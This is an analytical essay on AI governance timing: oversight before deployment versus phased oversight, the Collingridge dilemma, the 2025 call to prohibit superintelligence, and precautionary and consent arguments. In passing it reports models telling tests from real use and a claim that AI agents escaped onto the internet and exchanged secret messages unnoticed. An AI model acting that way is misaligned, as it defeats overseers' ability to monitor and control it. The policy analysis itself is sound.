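# Whether AI Oversight Should Precede Deployment or Be Phased In

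## Oversight before deployment and oversight in phases: what the two positions say

People who want oversight of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when it should begin. Under *oversight first*, a developer may deploy a system only after stated checks or institutions are in place. Under *phased oversight*, deployment may go ahead while governments or companies introduce rules, institutions or permitted uses in steps. Deployment means putting a system to real use, either inside the developer's company or by releasing it to others.

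Both arrangements exist outside AI. A company may not sell a new medicine until a public authority has approved it. The United States made the required trials much stricter after the drug thalidomide caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues recall in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025).

Cars in Britain, by contrast, went on sale without prior approval, and rules followed as traffic grew. Parliament passed Motor Car Acts in 1896 and 1903, and a Royal Commission followed in 1905, which reviewed both Acts and made 24 proposals. According to Cunnane's *Royal conclusions*, a magazine history of transport law, a 5 mph limit already applied to some heavy vehicles on certain roads, and operators could tolerate it only because the authorities rarely enforced it. In 1962 road accidents killed 6,709 people,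 761 of them children, according to *Traffic in Towns*, a British report on the growth of motor traffic.

### The case for each position

The argument for requiring oversight before deployment starts from irreversible harm, which nobody can undo by withdrawing the technology later. If some of the harms from AI are irreversible, evidence that arrives with the harm is too late, so somebody has to produce it beforehand. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work, arguing that nobody can recall, patch or contain a strategically capable AGI with the wrong goals once it is in use. A less speculative case is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that such a release gives permanent access to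 the model's abilities, and concludes that developers should not release a model at all if they cannot do so safely. The argument holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as the losses from waiting are small compared with the harm from a mistake.

Phased oversight avoids losing benefits to delay, but the stronger argument for it is that the checks depend on knowledge that only use produces. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) lists sources of harm that an inspector cannot identify by examining a system before people use it: users adapt to it, other systems interact with it, its outputs end up in training data, and the people it affects change their behaviour in response. Testing before release has also become less reliable. In *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that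 models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) takes this argument furthest. Laws and guidelines adopted since 2019 increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or that its capacity for catastrophe is limited, and current tests cannot establish either. A rule that requires such proof before deployment will either block deployment or allow it on evidence for a weaker claim. An advocate of oversight first can accept this and answer that deployment should then be blocked. The two sides therefore disagree less about how good the tests are than about how bad the worst plausible harm is and whether limited use would reveal it in time.

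In 2023 a number of public figures signed a letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments". *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) judges the letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. This experience is fair evidence about harms that build up gradually, but weak evidence about a harm that would come once and without warning.

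Some developers try to hold both views, applying one or the other depending on the risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable where the harm would be severe. It also acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, and it defers addressing certain risks until more is known about the abilities behind them.

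Lawyers call regulation *ex ante* if it applies before anyone uses a product and *ex post* if it responds after the product has caused harm. Oversight before deployment is ex ante by definition. Phased oversight can also include ex ante rules, since a government can introduce advance checks one at a time. Relying entirely on lawsuits, apologies and emergency patches is a different policy. *The Moral Check* (2026) opposes it, arguing that taking down a file cannot recover stolen credentials or unmonitored copies.

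Governments can also end up deploying AI before overseeing it without having chosen that order. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from American states, found that policy discussion began after AI was already in wide use and largely left out the possibility of slowing or refusing its adoption.

### Three meanings of "phased"

With phased dates, a legislature passes a law whose duties begin at different times, often with a grace period before the authorities enforce them. The usual reason is that regulators first need staff and companies first need standards to comply with.

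Under phased access, a developer or regulator starts with a few users or a few permitted uses and expands access as evidence comes in. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes this for AI systems that carry out research. These systems would gain more autonomy only after proving reliable with less, and the institution running them would keep the power to suspend them immediately. That power makes the phases worthwhile. If the last phase is publishing a model's weights, nobody can reverse it, however careful the earlier steps were.

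*Capability triggers* impose duties when a model reaches a stated ability, such as being able to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. People in the field call these "if-then" commitments. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage risks as their models grew more capable. Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. A trigger has an advantage over a fixed date because it depends on how far the technology has advanced. Its weakness is that somebody must notice when a model reaches the stated ability, and unreliable testing makes that uncertain.

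A law can require checks before sale and still be phased in over years. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires checks before companies put high-risk systems on the market, but its duties start on successive dates. Until a given duty starts, products can go on sale without the check. A capability trigger can also combine the two approaches, with strict checks before deployment for models above a capability threshold and none for models below it.

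### Five questions for describing a scheme

Because the labels overlap, it is more informative to ask of any scheme:

1. *Which act does the gate cover?* It may be training, internal deployment (the developer's own use of a model before or without public release) or release. A gate at release does nothing about harm that a model causes while only its developer is using it.
2. *Who decides?* It may be the developer, an outside assessor or a public authority. At present a small number of private companies make many of the important choices about the most capable models, including when to release them, as Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*.
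3. *Who bears the burden of proof?* Somebody must produce the evidence, and the scheme must settle what follows if it is missing. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) compares AI with the certification of aircraft, where evidence accumulates as engineers build the system. In AI, companies typically assemble it after deployment, when someone questions their compliance.
4. *What happens by default if nobody decides?* Two authorities may run the same test with the same staff. If one regime treats silence as refusal and the other treats it as consent after 90 days, they are very different regimes.
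5. *Can anyone reverse the decision?* A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot retrieve published weights, and it may find even the switch hard to use once hospitals or banks depend on the service.

A new medicine cannot be sold until a public authority approves it, and the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. Approval can be withdrawn, although that does not heal patients whom the drug has already harmed. Early motor cars could be sold without anyone's approval. The burden of proof fell on whoever wished to complain, cars stayed in use by default, and reversing this became harder every year.

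### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why the timing is hard. Avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing that it has or will have harmful effects and being able to change it, and Collingridge argued that these conditions seldom coincide. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its social consequences to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

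Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee problems such as air pollution or leaded petrol. Dust from cars was already a concern, and in May 1906 a member for Cheshire asked in Parliament what the government would do about the nuisance it caused farmers, according to Hansard (1906), the record of British parliamentary debates.

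A technology becomes harder to change as other things develop around it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018) describes how roads, car parks and repair facilities developed around the car. Voters were also part of the car's entrenchment. *Traffic in Towns* predicted that car-owners would before long be a majority of the electorate and that governments would be increasingly preoccupied with their wishes. Competition between firms or states also makes change harder, because rivals race to perfect one design and stop looking for alternatives. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, count this among the neglected parts of Collingridge's theory.

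Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the related claim that law lags behind technology. As the writer Larry Downes put it in 2009, "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, treats Collingridge's dilemma as in a sense the same problem, with more emphasis on social causes and an implicit suggestion that governments should step in early. The two are worth distinguishing because a parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what law to write.

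Each side of the AI debate emphasizes a different half of the dilemma. Those who fear entrenchment conclude that rules must come early. Eguiluz and colleagues argue that biased decision systems are hard to scrutinize and repair once they are part of an institution's routine. Those who fear regulating without enough knowledge oppose detailed early mandates, which Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* risk locking first assumptions into law. Thierer objects that calls for early control rarely come with a blueprint; society, in Thierer's view, will adapt and "muddle through" as it has before. Chesterman gives historical examples that support each side: the American moratorium on stem-cell research in 2001, after which the country fell behind, and two decades of inaction on social media.

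Rules can become entrenched too. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk as one side of an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

Collingridge's own remedy, which differs from both positions, is to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Since mistakes are certain, people should be able to discover an error quickly and undo it cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge even said that we ought to avoid decisions that cannot be taken in small steps. Applied to AI, this favours phased access where each step is reversible, and it counts against releases that nobody can recall. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and a developer cannot tell how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the errors will be, which Collingridge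 says nobody can have.

### Whether the dilemma is a fixed law

Croy avoids the dilemma by denying that knowledge is all or nothing. Nobody in 1990 could foresee everything about the electric car, but people could forecast its effects far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* also argues that the dilemma is not a true one. Eguiluz and colleagues argue that it arises from human decisions and institutions and so is not a constant of nature.

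The fullest evidence comes from Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. When a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, control usually lagged and then caught up: "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", and cleaned them up afterwards. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to understand, yet Parson counts both as successes, because the risks were concentrated in relatively few facilities or standardised designs, engineers could build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. In the 1970s biologists paused early recombinant DNA experiments while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Parson concedes this last case may have been luck.

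These successes give phased oversight less support than they seem to. Parson says that catching up later counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Parson also places AI among the diffuse, loosely defined technologies whose risks have been harder to manage. Parson therefore recommends acting early, while knowledge is still weak, under rules that regulators can later tighten, loosen or redirect.

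Governments can also try to learn more about the risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recommends starting with process rules designed to reveal risks, because waiting for "enough" evidence can block needed action. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favors public disclosure, access for outside researchers and adverse event reporting. Outside researchers can examine a model before its release if the developer gives them access. Adverse event reports come only from systems already in use, so they help least where the first serious event would be irreversible.

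## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until two conditions hold: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

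The demand is stricter than a check before deployment because it also covers development. A company that trained a superintelligent system but never released it would still violate the prohibition. Developers bear the burden of proof, and the prohibition continues if scientists remain divided or the public unconvinced. The institute's 2023 letter, the forerunner of the statement, asked for a pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and more than 33,700 people signed it, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

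### Who signed, who declined, and what followed

The signatories come from opposite ends of American politics and from outside it. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent AI researchers, signed, as did five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice (Barack Obama's national security adviser), a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute had more than 15,000 signatures on launch day and has since listed 134,015. Supporters differ on whether to call the proposal a ban. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the launch, said that "experts want to ban it", while Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

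The major AI labs declined to join the call, according to *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears*. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). These requests suggest why the labs declined, since a company can support all of them and continue building. Representative Greg Casar of Texas told reporters that some in the industry also object to a mandatory pause in one country without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some employees have gone further than their employers and support a legal ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at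 Google DeepMind named in Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the two conditions with one change. It requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", whereas the 2025 statement says "will be done". The newer wording is weaker because a safe method might exist that a hurried developer does not use. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by online video creators, asks for a global slowdown through international agreements.

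In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Unlike the statement, the bill that Sanders and Casar drafted would ban superintelligence permanently, so neither scientific agreement nor public approval would lift the ban unless Congress changed the law. But the bill's pause on other advanced AI would end once a new federal agency had set safety rules, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders explains in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

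Other governments asked for less, in two texts that contain no prohibition. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asking for mandatory testing before deployment and for work towards an international institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. On 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the text in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), committing to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to independent assessment. LawZero, Bengio's organisation, also signed.

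The institute's requests have become more specific. In September 2026 Anthony Aguirre, by then its president, asked every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself. Under these licences, companies would have to guarantee that their systems were safe and controllable, so the burden of proof would remain on them, as in the statement.

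### The argument from irreversible harm

The case for prohibition usually applies the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved that it will occur. Of the principle's many versions, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known ones. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Participants at the 1998 Wingspread conference went further and said that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof, and that the decision process should be "open, informed and democratic". The Rio wording would support mandatory testing of AI models, but the two conditions in the statement are much closer to the Wingspread version.

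Philosophers have tried to make the idea precise with *maximin*, the decision rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 points, depending on luck, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first option, because its worst result is one point better, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

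The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule. Drawing on John Rawls, who had used maximin in a theory of justice, Gardiner argued in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) that it is reasonable to avoid the worst case when four conditions hold together. Applied to superintelligence, they give this argument:

1. Superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control, and the threat is credible.
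2. Nobody can attach a reliable probability to that outcome.
3. The outcome is unacceptable.
4. Waiting guarantees an acceptable situation, and people care relatively little about what they might gain beyond it by building now.
5. When a choice has these four features, people should take the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
6. The worst outcome of a prohibition is less bad than the worst outcome of building now, because governments can lift a prohibition and nobody can reverse an extinction.
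7. Governments should therefore prohibit the development of superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

### Whether superintelligence meets Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner asks for a credible threat so that people need not guard against every imaginable disaster. The evidence that superintelligence poses such a threat is indirect. AI agents have already escaped their developers' control. According to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. This is good evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence that a failure could end in extinction, because a system would also need the ability to overpower people trying to stop it. According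 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik counts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, even if people think it very unlikely. Superintelligence passes that test, but the test is lenient. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, points out that earlier writers applied the same reasoning to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, examples that now look "badly out of date" (Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*).

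The condition about unknown probabilities is easier to meet. Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely, and there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate it. Sunstein distinguishes cases where people know nothing about the probability from cases of "bounded uncertainty", where they know at least a range. Suppose everyone agreed that the chance was between 1% and 50%. Gardiner's condition would then be only partly met, but the case for waiting would be barely weaker, because a 1% chance of killing everyone is already a strong reason to wait. An opponent of prohibition who disputes this condition would have to show that the chance is tiny to weaken the case much.

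Hardly anyone disputes that human extinction is unacceptable. Permanent loss of control is less clearly unacceptable, because it covers everything from enslavement to a comfortable life under benevolent machines. The argument is strongest if it rests on extinction.

The premise about gains is the weakest. Sunstein doubts that such a premise is ever true where people disagree about policy, because if people lost almost nothing by giving something up, nobody would need a principle to recommend it. With AI, he writes, eliminating the worst cases would also mean giving up "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". The American public also cares about these gains. In a poll for the institute, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 67% of adults thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

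Defenders of the premise have two answers. The first is that people can have most of the gains without superintelligence. The signatory Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" without building smarter-than-human systems. Superintelligence would add relatively little if such tools could deliver most of what people want, but nobody knows how far they can go. It also becomes harder to say which general-purpose models are merely tools as they contribute more to science.

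The economist Jonathan Aldred offers the other answer, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them, so people may care little about a gain in Gardiner's sense even when it is huge. This saves the premise, but *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* presents proofs that the principle is difficult to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Someone who accepts no such trade-off would have to oppose every activity that even slightly raised the risk of catastrophe, however useful it was.

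A different decision rule, *minimax regret*, avoids the problem. Under this rule, people choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what they got and the best they could have got. In an invented example, a safe superintelligence is worth 100 if it comes now and 80 if it comes after a delay, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If superintelligence would have been safe all along, the regret from waiting is 20. If it would have been catastrophic, the regret from building it now is 1,080, the gap between −1,000 and the 80 that waiting would have brought. The rule therefore favours waiting, even though the lost benefits count in full. But it ignores probability, so it still needs Gardiner's requirement that the threat be credible, and the example assumes that waiting does lead to a safe system.

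Some philosophers doubt that precaution can be reduced to one rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a direct reply to Gardiner, argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. A careful navigator checks the depth and slows down in fog, and seldom has to choose between full speed and staying in port. This approach fits phased oversight, provided that mistakes along the way are survivable.

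### The harms of waiting

Sunstein's broader objection is that precautions against an uncertain danger also harm people and create risks of their own. A government determined to eliminate the worst case in every possible pandemic might have to keep people at home "today, tomorrow and the day after". If the precautionary principle forbids any option that might cause serious harm, it also forbids prohibiting superintelligence, since people may die of diseases that a superintelligence would have cured.

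Under Gardiner's conditions, the rule gives priority to avoiding human extinction, even over preventing deaths that a cure would have averted. Those deaths are a grave loss, but humanity survives them and can change its policy later, which is impossible after extinction. Sunstein himself notes that delay can allow people to learn, turning an uncertain danger into one with a known probability.

The answer fails if waiting carries its own credible risk of extinction. If only a superintelligence could stop an engineered plague, for example, both options would have an unacceptable worst outcome, and maximin would no longer clearly favour prohibition. Supporters of the statement can reply that this scenario is too speculative to count, but they must judge it by the same standard of credibility as an AI takeover. If both threats meet that standard, the dispute depends on which is more likely, and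 by assumption nobody knows that.

The objection that delay harms individual patients is harder to answer, because humanity's survival does not compensate someone who dies waiting. Gambling on superintelligence could be rational for a person with a fatal disease even if it would be reckless for a healthy twenty-year-old. However, Bryson Gillette found that 45% of those who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions were 55 or older, and that supporters tended to be young. The survey did not ask respondents to imagine themselves ill, so it does not settle how patients feel, but it gives no sign that those nearest to death want to take the risk on everyone's behalf. Economists have modeled the trade-off between the lives saved by earlier progress and the risk of losing everything.

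### The argument from consent

Someone who rejects every premise about maximin can still support the statement, because the demand for public buy-in has a separate justification. If superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever builds it exposes everyone to that risk. Developers may accept a grave risk for themselves, but they have no authority to accept it for other people, so imposing it on everyone requires authorisation from more than the developers. As Aguirre said at the launch, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

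On this argument, a company can wrong people even if its system turns out to be harmless, just as a drunk driver wrongs other road users even when nobody is hurt. The argument also explains why the statement has two conditions. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still refused it, perhaps because they disliked the idea of a world run by machines, the prohibition would stay.

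An obvious objection to the consent argument is that modern life would stop if every risk needed everyone's consent. Drivers and power stations endanger people who never agreed to it. Defenders can accept this and ask instead for collective authorisation, through a legislature or another body that answers to the people at risk. But a legislature can speak only for its own country. If the United States licensed a superintelligence, Kenyans would bear the same danger without having consented. One signatory makes the related complaint in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the upside. The consent argument therefore requires international agreement, which is much harder to obtain than a national law.

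Patients can also appeal to consent, since nobody asked if they agreed to wait. The usual answer is that exposing people to a new danger is different from declining to create a benefit that does not yet exist. Many people find that distinction natural, but those who judge policies only by their results reject it. For them, the argument from consent adds little to the argument from harm.

### What Americans told the institute's pollsters

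The institute's evidence on public opinion comes from an online survey of 2,000 American adults that the firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm weighted the sample to match the national population and reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many AI researchers believed such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

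When asked how developers should proceed, 30% of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) The institute cites the combined 64%. Another 16% favoured development, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, meaning systems about as good as skilled professionals, 17% said never and 40% wanted proof of safety first, according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In separate questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed it, while 64% supported an immediate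 pause until advanced AI is proven safe.

The institute has overstated what these figures show. Tegmark claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that counts everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", including people who were undecided and people content with ordinary commercial development. Respondents also could and did support several approaches at once. The three most popular included both regulation "like software" and regulation like pharmaceuticals. Support for a pause therefore does not mean that people prefer it to the alternatives.

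The finding that 64% would forbid superhuman AI or demand proof of safety is more reliable, because that question made people choose. Opposition to development under current conditions also rose with knowledge of what current AI can do, from 49% of the lowest scorers on a quiz to 72% of the highest. But 52% of people working in AI supported unrestricted development. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that in a later poll for the institute, of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, more than eight in ten favoured human oversight of AI systems. Few people would argue against oversight in general, so that result is weak evidence of support for prohibition.

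The 2025 poll is fair evidence that public buy-in was missing in the United States, but it does not show how much support would count as buy-in. The signatories have set no threshold, and if 30% of adults would refuse superintelligence even after proof of safety, support could reach about 70% at most. The poll also leaves out most of the people whom the technology would put at risk.

### Who would judge, and who would obey

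Critics can make a similar complaint about "broad scientific consensus". The statement does not specify a test or a judge, which disciplines count, how many dissenters are too many, or what evidence should persuade them. A government could therefore cite any disagreement to continue the prohibition, or appoint a sympathetic panel to end it. Since current tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives, no honest panel could give its approval today. This makes the proposal, which Russell describes as a safety requirement, hard to distinguish from a ban of unknown length.

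Supporters can answer that a one-sentence statement is not a statute, and that lawmakers routinely turn broad standards into procedures. The Sanders–Casar bill would create an expert board to advise the new agency, and Aguirre's licences would also need an authority to grant them. An agency could then decide whether a system is safe enough, but this changes the condition, because an agency can approve a system while most scientists still object. Supporters can also defend the lack of a test by saying that developers who cannot show that their product is safe have no right to complain that the standard is too high. That reply will persuade only people who already accept that developers should bear the burden of proof.

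Someone must also decide which systems the prohibition covers before anyone has built them. The statement's preamble, which thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", a higher bar than the press release's "most". The bill sets a much lower bar, covering any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, according to Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also ban "precursor" abilities such as deceiving humans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Any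 such law must still set a threshold, and developers may learn that they have crossed a high one only after training the system, while a low one forbids useful tools that the signatories want to keep.

States that refuse to join pose the most serious practical problem. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Neither the United States nor China has signed the call that Finland published. If one country stops and a rival continues, the country that stopped faces the same danger and has less influence over the result. A prohibition in one country therefore does not guarantee the acceptable minimum that Gardiner's conditions require in the argument from irreversible harm.

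Advocates of prohibition have several answers. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban and support it with export controls. Aguirre wants governments to exclude companies from their markets if they cannot meet basic safety requirements, which would put pressure on foreign developers whether or not their own governments agreed. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and declined to endorse the bill, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Advocates can also argue that superintelligence would kill whoever built it first, so every state has a selfish reason to stop. This argument would persuade only leaders who believe in the danger, and Trump's speech suggests that he does not, or at least that he thinks losing the race would be worse.

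A prohibition in one country could still help if that country is far enough ahead. Trump claims that the United States leads China "by a lot". If so, an American halt would stop the developers closest to superintelligence and leave time to negotiate with the rest, perhaps some years or only months, depending on the size of the lead.

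## Treating a new technology as an experiment on society

Developers cannot discover some effects of a technology before anyone uses it, so they may be unable to satisfy a rule that prohibits the technology until they show it is safe. When Apple launched the iPhone, no laboratory could have tested what would happen once almost everyone carried a smartphone, and nobody demanded a test. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, contrasts that launch with a new cancer drug, for which people would have insisted on a decade of trials.

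The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) argued in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that introducing a technology whose effects are unknown is an experiment on society, and that it should meet conditions like those for medical research on people. His proposal is a form of phased oversight, with conditions for starting, expanding and stopping.

### Effects that appear only in use

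The proposal rests on the main argument for phased oversight, which is that some effects of a technology can be learned only by using it. If so, a rule that forbids use until developers know every effect would forbid use permanently.

Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, gives reasons to think this applies strongly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Standard tests check for abilities the testers already know about, and good results may not carry over to a school or a hospital. A test that claims to measure fairness may measure something else. No test of a model can measure lost jobs, which depend on what employers do with it. Forecasts help only a little, because larger models sometimes have abilities that smaller ones lacked (researchers dispute whether size itself is the cause). Organisations also have to learn, by using a model, which rules and habits their staff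 need to use it well.

These arguments count only against requiring complete knowledge before use, which few people demand. Checks before use may still be useful, and learning from use need not mean exposing everyone, since a few hundred users are often enough to reveal a common fault.

### From trial and error to permissionless innovation

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter about the breakdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that people should try nothing without a guarantee against mistakes. Under such a rule, he wrote, "you can't do anything new at all", and the steam engine would never have survived. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people find the faults by using them, so fewer trials leave more faults in place.

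Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means preventing errors, usually through central regulation. Resilience means recovering from errors and learning from them. He agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but thinks resilience is usually better. According to Short's (1990) review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise prevention may do more harm than good, partly because people lose the safety improvements that a new technology would have brought.

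This directly conflicts with Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle. Both Wildavsky and Gardiner assume that people don't know how likely a disaster is, but Gardiner concludes that they should avoid the worst case, while Wildavsky concludes that they should try things and recover. The choice between them depends on whether anyone would be left to recover. Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown "in small doses" is good when the doses really are small.

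Short also argues that some of the safety Wildavsky credits to trial and error came from governments monitoring public health, which is a kind of anticipation. Short's other complaint is that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society and neglects who suffers the harms. People injured by somebody else's error may not be consoled that the average person is now safer.

AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) applies the book to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It concludes that AI safety cannot be separated from AI progress, and that open-source AI is essential because a system stays resilient only if its parts face risks. This application is doubtful because, as Short points out, backups protect a system only if one part can fail without the others failing too. Products built on the same open model share its faults, and nobody can recall the model once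 it is released.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, draws on Wildavsky's letter but goes further than its call for a balance between anticipation and resilience. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) argues that developers should by default be free to experiment without asking anyone, and that whoever wants to restrict them should bear the burden of proof. His main example is the internet, on which commercial use was illegal until 1989. Online shopping, search engines and social networks followed once the restriction ended. Nobody had noticed what the restriction was preventing, because people do not miss services that do not yet exist.

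The internet's history is good evidence about technologies whose early mistakes people can correct, but it is less help in deciding who should bear the burden of proof in general. If some effects appear only in use, neither critics nor developers can produce evidence beforehand of whether those effects are harmful. Whichever side has to prove its case will lose, so assigning the burden of proof nearly decides the outcome.

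Thierer allows an exception in *The Precautionary Principle* (2022), a post for the Technology Liberation Front blog, where he accepts restrictions in advance if a threat is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". A takeover by superintelligent AI would be irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about whether the threat is tangible and immediate, and Thierer's test doesn't specify how much evidence would settle that.

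### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but people have learned little from fifty years of running reactors about storing waste for 10,000 years. Since companies introduce such technologies anyway, van de Poel wants the experiments to be deliberate, so that people learn from them and those exposed have some protection.

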